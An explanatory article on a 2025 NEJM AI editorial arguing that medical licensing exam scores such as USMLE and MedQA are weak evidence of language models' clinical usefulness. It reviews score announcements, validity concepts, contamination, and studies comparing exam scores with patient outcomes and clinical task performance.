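# Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer's "It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark" (2025)

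## The editorial and the exam scores it answered

*It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark* is an editorial by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer. It appeared in February 2025 in NEJM AI (volume 2, number 2, article AIe2401235), a journal on artificial intelligence in medicine from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It is about the practice of testing large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions from medical licensing exams. These questions serve as a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. In the abstract, Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer write that licensing exams have become the default benchmarks for language models in health care, and that people use the scores to justify putting models into clinics. They call these benchmarks "fundamentally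 limited as signals for assessing true clinical utility".

Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit and evaluate AI systems, was at the University of California, Berkeley when the editorial appeared and is now a visiting fellow at Stanford and a faculty affiliate of Stanford RegLab. Daneshjou, a dermatologist, and Alsentzer are both assistant professors of biomedical data science at Stanford. Daneshjou develops and tests AI systems for medicine, and Alsentzer works on machine learning that supports clinical decisions.

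### The exam and the benchmark

The exam at issue is mainly the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step series of exams that people take to get a physician's licence in the US. Students usually take Step 1 after two years of classroom teaching and often spend 300 to 400 hours preparing for it, according to *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023). Step 1 covers basic science, drugs and the mechanisms of disease. Step 2 comes near the end of medical school, after a year and a half or more of clinical rotations, and tests diagnosis and the management of patients. Residency programmes often look at the Step 2 score when they decide whom to interview. Doctors generally take Step 3 after six months to a year of postgraduate training, and they must pass it to practise without supervision. The pass mark varies from year to year but is about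 60% of the multiple-choice questions, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), which cites the exam's website.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), a position paper, describes the exam as a check on the baseline knowledge a person needs before treating patients. It compares the exam with the SAT, which is only a proxy for how well a student will do at college. The exam is also not the only check, since a candidate who reaches Step 3 has already spent a couple of years around patients under supervision.

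Kung and colleagues chose the USMLE to test AI because the exam's makers control its difficulty closely and its raw scores had stayed stable for ten years. They also liked its dense questions, which combine a patient's history, examination findings and laboratory values, and often make several similar diagnoses look possible. Raji explained the exam's popularity more bluntly in an interview with Science News, *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, saying that "medical exams are just the most available medical tests out there".

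Most developers use a substitute for the exam. MedQA, a public dataset of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, is perhaps the most commonly used multiple-choice benchmark in medicine, according to the medical AI researcher Qiao Jin. Papers often label it "MedQA-USMLE", which suggests a closer tie to the exam than exists. Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine*, counted 12,723 questions in the dataset, of which only 300 came from the exam body's tutorial materials. The rest came from commercial websites, and the dataset's makers gave no details of who wrote those questions or how they were checked.

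A MedQA item has a vignette (a short written patient case that contains the facts needed to answer), a question and a list of options. Here is an invented one:

> A 52-year-old man wakes at night with severe pain in his right big toe. The joint is red, hot and swollen. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped crystals that are negatively birefringent under polarized light, and a culture grows no bacteria. What is the most likely diagnosis?
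>
> (A) Rheumatoid arthritis
> (B) Gout
> (C) Septic arthritis
> (D) Pseudogout

The answer key lists B, so a model gets 1 for B and 0 for any other letter. Pseudogout is close to the right answer, since it also involves crystals in the joint, but it earns the same 0 as rheumatoid arthritis. The benchmark score is the percentage of items answered correctly, so 481 right answers out of 500 is 96.2%. Random guessing would score about 25%.

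As Jin points out, no clinician has to read anything, which makes the test cheap to run. It also means that reasoning isn't scored. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* ran its multiple-choice tests with software settings that let the model produce only a single option letter. Small choices of format also affect the score. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on the four-option version of MedQA and 78.6% on the harder five-option version.

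### From the pass mark to 96%

In February 2023 Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, performed at or near the pass mark on all three steps. They took 376 sample questions released on the exam's website in June 2022, removed those with images, and gave ChatGPT the rest in several formats. Physicians marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. On the multiple-choice questions as printed, ChatGPT scored 55.8% on Step 1, 59.1% on Step 2 and 61.3% on Step 3.

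Those figures leave out the indeterminate answers. Including them lowers the scores to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%. A student who doesn't choose an option gets no credit, so the lower figures seem the fairer comparison with a human candidate. On those figures, ChatGPT would have failed every step. The news still attracted attention. At the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to develop the exam, Yaneva, Jurich and colleagues submitted each public sample item to ChatGPT three times to study how well results on sample items apply to a real USMLE.

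GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, clearly scored high enough to pass. On official practice materials bought from the exam body, it averaged 86.7% on both the 376-question sample exam and a self-assessment set of 2,173 questions. GPT-3.5 scored 58.8% and 53.6%, respectively. On MedQA, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, while Med-PaLM, a Google model adapted to medicine, scored 67.2%.

About one in seven of the official questions refers to a photograph, chart or other image, and the version of GPT-4 tested could not process images. It still chose the right option for about 70% of those questions in the self-assessment set and about 80% in the sample exam. The researchers attributed this to logical reasoning and test-taking strategy. A model can therefore answer a multiple-choice question correctly without seeing all the evidence.

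Companies were soon advertising with these numbers. In July 2023 OpenEvidence (2023), a startup that makes a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors, announced the first AI to score above 90% on the USMLE. In its press release, the company listed scores of 59% for ChatGPT and 86% for Google's Med-PaLM 2, and claimed that single-point differences on the benchmark translate into "highly impactful differences in AI performance". But OpenEvidence had used the official 2022 sample exam, according to Roger (2023) in *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam*, while Google's figure was for MedQA, so differences of a point or two between the two companies' scores mean very little.

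In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 96% on MedQA. Newer systems have since replaced all of these models, but the practice of announcing exam scores has continued.

### Perfect scores after the editorial

On 15 August 2025, six months after the editorial, OpenEvidence (2025) announced "the first AI in history to score a perfect 100%" on the USMLE. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*) that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, had scored 97% in OpenEvidence's own evaluation. He agreed that a USMLE score is not the best way to evaluate the product in a clinical context, and presented the result as helpful to students preparing for the exam.

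As in 2023, the score seems to have come from practice questions, not a live sitting. According to Trust AI's press release *Isaac OneHealth Achieves Perfect 100% on Medical Licensing Examination* (2025), OpenEvidence's test had 324 questions, and Trust AI's own assistant, which it built for dentists, got full marks on the same set. Dendritic Health claims 100% for a product called Neural Consult, on sets of 94, 109 and 122 questions for the three steps. A perfect score no longer helps a hospital choose between products once even a dental tool can get one on a physicians' exam.

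OpenEvidence scored lower in an outside test. For *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) drew 500 MedQA questions at random and entered them by hand on OpenEvidence's website in September 2025. The tool got 89.6% right (95% CI 86.6% to 92.0%), against 96.2% for GPT-5. Vishwanath and colleagues compare this with the company's claim of 100%. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and the version on the website may not have been the one in the announcement. Still, the product that doctors use missed 52 questions written in the same style, about a month after the company announced a perfect score.

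The next perfect score came in September 2026. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's new model, Darwin, was the first to reach 100% on MedQA. The perfect score OpenEvidence announced in 2025, also as a first, was on a different test, a set of USMLE questions. Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* that Darwin is available only by application, to partner institutions and researchers.

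The margin over other models was tiny. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, which work out at two, five and six wrong answers. Some of those answers may not have been medically wrong. Alwakeel and colleagues found that the paper introducing MedQA had printed a medically incorrect answer in one of its examples, and if similar errors remain among the 660, a model has to reproduce them to get full marks. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page, which records 13 models' answers to 1,000 of the questions, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models are so close to full marks that the score barely separates them.

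OpenEvidence wrote, as a caveat to Darwin's results, that the benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to aid their own judgment. The company made a sharper objection when a comparison in *Nature Medicine* found general-purpose models ahead of specialist tools, replying that other models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recalled the 100% announcement of 2025 and asked whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative of real medicine if the tool had done badly.

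### Construct validity and criterion validity

In the theory of testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The same test can therefore have good construct validity for one claim and poor construct validity for another. For example, the written part of a driving test, with its multiple-choice questions on road signs, speed limits and right of way, is a good measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor measure of whether they can drive, because nobody who takes it has to steer or brake.

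Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test. To check it for the written driving test, a researcher could follow new drivers for a year and see whether the high scorers had fewer crashes. They might, but this may be because careful people both study harder and drive more cautiously. In that case, the score would predict crashes without measuring driving skill.

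Construct validity concerns whether choosing the right option after a MedQA vignette measures clinical reasoning, medical knowledge, or to some extent just skill at exams, as GPT-4's success on questions with images it never saw would suggest. Criterion validity concerns whether models with higher scores make better decisions about real patients. Testing this requires both benchmark scores and clinical evaluations for many models. Kim and Yoon (2025) compared the two and found a moderate correlation of 0.59. The editorial's conclusion about "clinical utility" is largely a claim about criterion validity, but the reasons Science News reports for it, chiefly that exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases, bear more directly on construct validity.

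## The argument against exam benchmarks

The editorial's main objection, according to Science News, is that exam questions can't measure clinical ability because they leave out the complexity of real cases and the judgement those cases require. The gout question, for example, requires almost none of the decisions a doctor would face, because its writer has already chosen the relevant facts and supplied the joint fluid results. A doctor in an emergency department first has to decide whether to put a needle into the joint. The culture then takes a day or more, so the doctor must decide about antibiotics before knowing whether bacteria will grow. Even when gout is certain, the safest drug depends partly on the patient's kidneys, and the latest kidney test may be two years old or in another hospital's records.

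Real care also involves a sequence of decisions. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* describes a typical encounter as running from symptoms and tests to treatment and follow-up, whereas most evaluations score each question separately. If a case takes five decisions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get the whole case right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), assuming that its mistakes are independent. Mistakes probably cluster in some cases, since a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to a wrong treatment plan, and the share of fully correct cases would then be higher. A per-question score doesn't show how mistakes are distributed across cases.

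Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer also object that exam benchmarks are inflexible, because one question format can't test different kinds of clinical work. A model summarising a long patient record can leave out a penicillin allergy or add a diagnosis that nobody made, and multiple-choice questions don't test for either mistake. Raji told Science News that a benchmark for question answering and recall is "very different" from one that checks summaries of doctors' notes.

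A weaker objection in the paper is that the exams reflect what physicians know, and so underrepresent nurses and other staff. That's true of the USMLE and MedQA, but other professions have exams too. *Navigating the digital transformation of healthcare learning through generative AI* reports that four Chinese models scored above 90% on text questions from China's nursing licensing exam, but only 48% to 61% on its image-based simulation items. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* covers Spain's specialty-entry exams for nurses, psychologists and pharmacists as well as doctors. Adding such exams to the usual benchmarks would largely meet the objection as stated. It would do less to cover what nurses learn at the bedside, such as noticing that a talkative patient has gone quiet.

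### What researchers had been testing

The best evidence for the editorial's picture of the field is a review that Bedi and colleagues published in JAMA in 2024. They collected 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 that evaluated language models on health care tasks. Only 5% used data from the care of real patients, and the others relied on material such as exam questions and vignettes. The studies most often tested medical knowledge (44.5%), followed by diagnosis (19.5%). Just four looked at clinical note-taking, one at writing prescriptions and one at assigning billing codes. Of the 519 studies, 95.4% measured accuracy, while 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity.

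The 44.5% figure covers all studies that tested medical knowledge, including those that didn't use exam questions. A human reviewer and GPT-4 sorted each study by its title and abstract, and the team checked the methods section only when the two disagreed, so it may have missed some uses of patient data. The review also counts every study equally, regardless of influence. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 40% of the 100 most-cited papers used hospital data and 60% used exam-style benchmarks. Exam questions are more common than patient data by either count, but the 5% figure may understate how often the more influential research used patient data.

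Raji attributes the use of exam benchmarks to convenience, since exams are the most available medical tests and make a dataset that is easy "to compile and put together and upload and download and run". *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* (December 2023) gives a similar reason and adds that people find exam results easy to understand. The same thing happens outside medicine. In *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter (2025) complains that standard benchmarks test language models on mathematics problems and hard science questions, which very few people use them for. He also cites a review of AI in law that found that the most valuable capabilities are the hardest to measure.

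Convenient benchmarks make it easier for outsiders to test medical AI, though. Vishwanath and colleagues could check OpenEvidence from the outside because anyone can download MedQA and type the questions into a website, which outsiders can't do with a hospital's private records.

### From scores to clinics

The editorial's most urgent claim is about the use of models in actual care. Raji says that people based their hopes for these systems on exam benchmarks, and that the "optimism is now translating into deployments" on real patients.

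Companies do mention exam scores alongside clinical use. In a passage reproduced by Human Progress, OpenEvidence announces its perfect USMLE score and describes its product as supporting the clinical decisions of over 40% of US physicians. This shows that the company thought the score would impress people, but not that any doctor or hospital chose the product because of it. Doctors may just have liked a fast search tool that cites its sources.

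There is little published evidence on how hospitals choose and use these tools. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites a review that found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical practice. It also cites an analysis of 1,016 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, none of which used a language model as of 2024. The link between scores and deployment is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly what companies advertise and what Raji has observed.

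### Claims that a score can support

Leaving out skills such as note-writing doesn't make the exam a bad test of medical knowledge, just as leaving out arithmetic doesn't make a spelling test bad. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* cites the Harvard assessment expert Daniel Koretz for the general principle that a score means nothing by itself and that what matters is the inference someone draws from it.

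The editorial's objections apply only to some of the claims people make from exam scores. Suppose a model scores 96% on MedQA and an older one scored 60%. It's reasonable to conclude that the new model is better at answering questions about textbook medicine. It's also fairly reasonable to try it as a revision aid for students, although the score doesn't measure the quality of its explanations. But a hospital that wants to let the model advise on patients also needs to know how it handles everything the questions leave out.

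Raji criticises the claims people make about exam benchmarks. In the interview, Raji says "we just have to be really careful about the claims we make" with such datasets, and objects that the benchmarks don't represent the applications people hope for. This is consistent with the abstract, which criticises exam scores as signals of clinical utility.

Kucharski asked whether people would have dismissed the exam if OpenEvidence's tool had done badly. On this reading, they shouldn't have, because a model that gets basic pharmacology wrong is a poor candidate for advising on drugs, and a low score would have been a warning. A high score removes that worry but not the others.

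*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* accepts that high scores document "substantial capability gains", but as scores approach the maximum, exams are losing even their modest use for ranking models. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs *MedQA* on new models, so its page for the benchmark is now an archive.

### The argument's origin in 2021

Raji, with Bender and colleagues, had already made a version of this argument about AI in general in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The paper's title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (there is a Carrot Room), and a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

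"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (2021), an earlier paper that Raji co-wrote, is mainly about two benchmarks: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on them as progress towards general vision or general language understanding, but the tasks were closer to "samples of convenience". GLUE's makers, for example, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and rejected some because of licensing problems or awkward formats. A good score on GLUE shows that a model can do the eight or nine tasks that remained, not that it understands language in general.

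Raji and colleagues describe how shared benchmarks helped speech recognition and machine translation from the 1980s onwards, when the tests closely resembled the job. They object that people later used benchmarks to measure vague, general abilities, and that companies then used the scores in marketing. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft presented a language model's result on the SuperGLUE benchmark as a milestone towards general AI. The paper also cites the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom may want 99% or more. A percentage on a medical exam likewise doesn't show how much harm the wrong answers would do.

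The medical case only partly fits this pattern. Professional examiners designed the USMLE carefully for a definite purpose, so it's hardly a Carrot Room. AI researchers chose convenience when they borrowed the exam, or collected similar questions from commercial websites, and treated the score as a measure of medical competence. Such shortcuts are still common across AI. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, cited in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

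### Why the argument doesn't show that models are bad at clinical work

If an exam score reveals little about how well a model writes notes, it can't show that the notes are poor. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) shares the editorial's criticisms of exam benchmarks, and its results are fairly encouraging. The researchers tested nine models, the newest from early 2025, on 37 benchmarks that cover much more than exam questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on clinical notes and 0.76 to 0.89 on communication with patients. They scored lower on clinical decision support, the category that includes MedQA, at 0.63 to 0.77. Their scores were generally lowest on administration, at 0.53 to 0.63.

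These averages mix different scoring rules, and a panel of AI models graded the free-text answers. The panel's agreement with clinicians was modest (0.47, where 1 is perfect), though clinicians agreed with one another slightly less (0.43). Other tests have produced lower scores. The best model scored 44.8% on a benchmark of real clinical text, according to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026). The models' performance seems to depend heavily on the task, and a critique of exams can't establish how well they perform on any given one.

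### Other complaints about exam passes

Some critics think the reported scores are too high. At GPT-4's launch, OpenAI said the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the score of 298 out of 400 and examined the comparison group. The 90th percentile matches figures for people who sat the Illinois exam in February, most of whom had already failed it in July. Repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers, so GPT-4 ranked higher among them. Martínez compared GPT-4 with July results, and made two more comparisons by estimating a bell curve of scores from official data and calculating how many people would fall below GPT-4.

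| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts the whole-exam result at the 48th percentile among people who passed, not the 45th. The researchers who first reported the bar result reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Better arithmetic can settle this kind of dispute. The indeterminate answers in ChatGPT's USMLE results raised a similar problem.

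Another complaint is that multiple-choice questions reward skill at taking tests. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues investigated this in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), using a fictional organ called the "Glianorex". A physician wrote a short description of the organ, including its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used it to write exam-style questions with four options each, 488 in all. They also translated the questions into French. Fourteen models then answered without access to the textbooks. Because the organ is fictional, a model relying on knowledge alone should have scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

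The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians, who each answered 100 of the English questions, scored 27% and said they had resorted to guessing. In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when given only the answer options. Its written reasoning included the claim that very specific answers are often correct in exams when the other choices are generic.

So a model can do far better than chance without the relevant knowledge. It is harder to say how many points on MedQA come from the same skill, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have left clues that professional examiners would have removed. The physicians rated the questions' quality highly (6.94 and 6.86 out of 7), but a well-written question can still contain clues to its answer. Some of DeepSeek-V3's guesses were also medically sensible, because it reasoned from real autoimmune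 diseases to the invented ones.

Training results also give the complaint some support. Griot and colleagues point out that Meerkat-7B, a small model trained on exam-style questions, beat its base model by 18.6% on medical benchmarks. Meditron-7B gained only 4% from a much larger collection of clinical text. Researchers still use questions about a fictional organ. For example, *Jev in Medicine* (2026) includes them in a test of whether newer systems recognise that a question has no answer.

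In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that passing an exam means something different for a machine, even if it hasn't seen the questions before. They start with contamination, where the test questions appear in a model's training data. On the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Contamination is another reason to suspect inflated scores, but their deeper point is that even a model that has never seen a particular question has seen many like it, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. It may therefore lack the reasoning that people use in exams and later at work. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Emily Bender, one of Raji's co-authors in 2021, with the observation that tests designed for humans lack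 construct validity for bots.

The point is stronger in medicine, where the written exam is only one of several checks. A pass is informative about a graduate partly because the graduate had to meet other requirements to get that far.

The part about shallow reasoning is less secure, since it describes the models of 2023 and evidence of this kind dates quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a business-school question that the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT got wrong after someone changed a few details. A commenter under the post reported that GPT-4 answered it correctly every time. In an update, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that researchers had tested GPT-4 on paywalled medical questions, which it was less likely to have memorised.

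The editorial is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it disputes what people conclude from a score, not the score itself. Science News's account of it doesn't mention inflated results or test-taking tricks. Its main objection is that the questions leave out most of a doctor's work, which is true whether a person or a model answers them. Raji says that multiple-choice scores don't indicate real doctors' performance. Better exam questions wouldn't be enough to meet this objection. Even if a model got full marks on a secret exam with no clues in the options, a hospital still wouldn't know whether it could summarise a patient's record without leaving out an allergy. *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case about misleading choices of data, tasks and metrics.

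## What exam scores predict, for doctors and for models

Raji told Science News that even for real doctors, multiple-choice questions are "not indicative of their actual performance". Researchers can check this by comparing doctors' exam scores with their patients' hospital records. Two large US studies have done so, and both found that the patients of higher-scoring doctors died slightly less often.

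### Doctors' scores and their patients

*The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019 for heart failure, heart attack, stroke, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers combined the Step 1, 2 and 3 scores of the 1,765 attending physicians into a single score and adjusted for differences between patients, hospitals and physicians. Each extra standard deviation in the score (roughly the gap between an average doctor and one at the 84th percentile) was associated with 5.51% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95% CI 0.90 to 0.99). Higher scores were also associated with shorter stays, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

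Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, used a different exam, set by the American Board of Internal Medicine for doctors who have just finished their residency. They studied 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients, and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had 8.0% lower seven-day mortality than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% CI 3.1% to 13.0%). Since 3.5% of all the patients died within seven days, that is a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 patients. The top quarter's patients were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. At 30 days, their mortality was only 3.5% lower and their readmission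 rate was not clearly different.

Gray and colleagues also had supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency, on "milestones" for knowledge, patient care, professionalism and other skills. Doctors with high overall ratings had no better patient outcomes than doctors with low ones. Their patients' seven-day mortality was 2.7% higher, a difference well within chance. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which the exam also covers, predicted none of the outcomes. These results count against the assumption that watching a doctor at work must be more informative than a written test.

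*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that ratings for professionalism and communication did predict how patients later described the doctor's behaviour. Exam scores often don't predict supervisors' ratings, which gives Raji some support. In family medicine, the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that Step scores predicted later exam results but did not correlate with milestone ratings. *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted by the United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 2 Clinical Knowledge* found no predictive link among trainee paediatricians in Pittsburgh either. Whether exams indicate "actual performance" therefore depends partly on whether performance means keeping patients alive or earning good ratings from supervisors.

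### How far to trust the link

Both mortality studies involved the organisations behind the exams. Norcini's co-authors included staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, and USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presented the result as support for the exam's "validity and importance". Gray works for ABIM, whose press release, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), says that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes. That overstates an 8% difference in mortality between the top and bottom quarters of scorers.

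Bryan Carmody, a paediatrician, makes nine criticisms of the Pennsylvania study in The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*. He points out that examinees' registration fees paid for it, and that no outside group can repeat it because nobody else has every physician's scores. The researchers left out patients who moved between hospitals. They also left out doctors who identified themselves as hospitalists, which is odd for a study of hospital care. Carmody also thinks the effect is small, putting the difference in mortality at 0.2 percentage points across two thirds of doctors and the reduction in length of stay at under two hours per standard deviation.

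His most serious objection is that medicine is "a team sport". The study assigns each death or survival to one attending physician, although emergency doctors, specialists, radiologists and intensive care staff may all have treated the patient. He also suspects that, because residency programmes select on USMLE results, high scorers get better training and better jobs, which may be what helps their patients.

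Gray and colleagues address some of these objections by comparing hospitalists within the same hospital. Working at a better hospital therefore can't by itself explain the high scorers' results, though better training still could. Other staff also affect whether patients survive, but this would normally make a real link between a doctor's knowledge and survival harder to detect, unless high scorers also tend to work with the best colleagues, which could create a false link.

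*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Pennsylvania data with a method that separates the influence of doctors from that of hospitals, and found the same odds ratio, 0.94. This isn't an independent replication, since the data are the same and the team again came largely from the National Board of Medical Examiners. Differences between physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for 12%, which leaves little room for a large effect. In these data 2.7% of patients died, so 6% lower odds would mean between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because people who failed the exam never became licensed and so aren't in the data.

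ABIM has since reported an 8% difference in seven-day patient mortality across more than 4,000 hospitalists taking its ongoing knowledge assessment. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* calls the absolute difference "pure noise" and objects that three of the study's authors were ABIM employees. The conflict of interest is real, but a small difference isn't necessarily noise in a sample this large. Outside the US, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance at MRCGP and MRCP(UK) assessments* also links poor results in postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action.

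Raji's remark therefore seems too strong. Exam scores do predict how doctors perform, but far too weakly to judge an individual doctor by. But these doctors had all passed the other checks in medical training, which a language model hasn't, so a few extra points may predict less about a model's performance.

### Whether higher-scoring models do better

No study has yet tied models' exam scores to patient deaths in this way. The broadest substitute is Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (2025), which collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies. Kim and Yoon checked whether models that scored higher on MedQA also did better in what they call real-world clinical settings.

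The studies used many different scoring scales, so Kim and Yoon relied on Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. For *n* models, when there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's place in one ranking and its place in the other. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Suppose that the models ranked first to fifth on MedQA come third, first, second, fifth and fourth at summarising patient records. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

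Kim and Yoon's result for MedQA was almost the same, at 0.59. In the example, a hospital that bought the model with the best exam score would get the third-best summariser out of five.

The correlation varied by type of task. It was 0.80 for treatment (based on only five tasks), 0.70 for both diagnosis and clinical knowledge, 0.52 for answering patients, 0.48 for overall management, and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. This fits the editorial's objection that one question format can't cover different kinds of clinical work.

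"Real-world" is a loose description of these results, though, since 66% came from multiple-choice tests and 78% used material from board exams, quizzes or vignettes. The study therefore partly shows that one exam predicts another. The shared multiple-choice format seems to inflate the correlation only a little, since it was 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks where people rated the answers. The source of the material mattered more. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with results on board exams but 0.54 with results on vignettes.

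MedQA predicted clinical results better than any other benchmark in the study, but some of the next-best predictors had nothing to do with medicine. GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, reached 0.54, and HumanEval, which consists of programming problems, reached 0.52. Much of MedQA's predictive power may simply reflect a model's general capability. A hospital could use almost any decent benchmark to compare the general capability of an old model and a much newer one.

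The 0.59 is also a rough estimate. Kim and Yoon compared an average of only 3.6 models per task. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. They also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. Their literature search ended in January 2025, and more than half of the results came from OpenAI's GPT family, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The data therefore provide little evidence about later models that reason at length before answering.

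### Exam questions matched to real patients

Alaa, Raji and colleagues tested MedQA against hospital records. For each question, they took the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten doctors' notes that mentioned it in the assessment and plan section. For the gout question, this would mean ten patients whose doctors had written down gout. The models had to work out the answer for each real case without a list of options.

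The main measure, α, is the probability that a model gets a real case right, given that it got the matched exam question right. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the real cases, with an α of 29%. Alaa and colleagues observe that α is generally little higher than a model's overall accuracy on real cases, and conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct clinical decision.

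But overall accuracy already includes the cases that α covers, so comparing the two makes the exam look less informative than it is. A fairer comparison is with β, the accuracy on real cases whose matched question the model got wrong. Alaa and colleagues don't report β, but it can be calculated from their other figures. If *A* is accuracy on all the real cases and *m* is the MedQA score, then

A = mα + (1 − m)β

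and therefore β = (A − mα) / (1 − m). For GPT-4, this is (0.28 − 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.29, or about 26%. The last column below gives the result of the same calculation for each model; the other figures are from the paper's preprint.

| Model | MedQA (m) | All real cases (A) | Real cases after a right exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer (β, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
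| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

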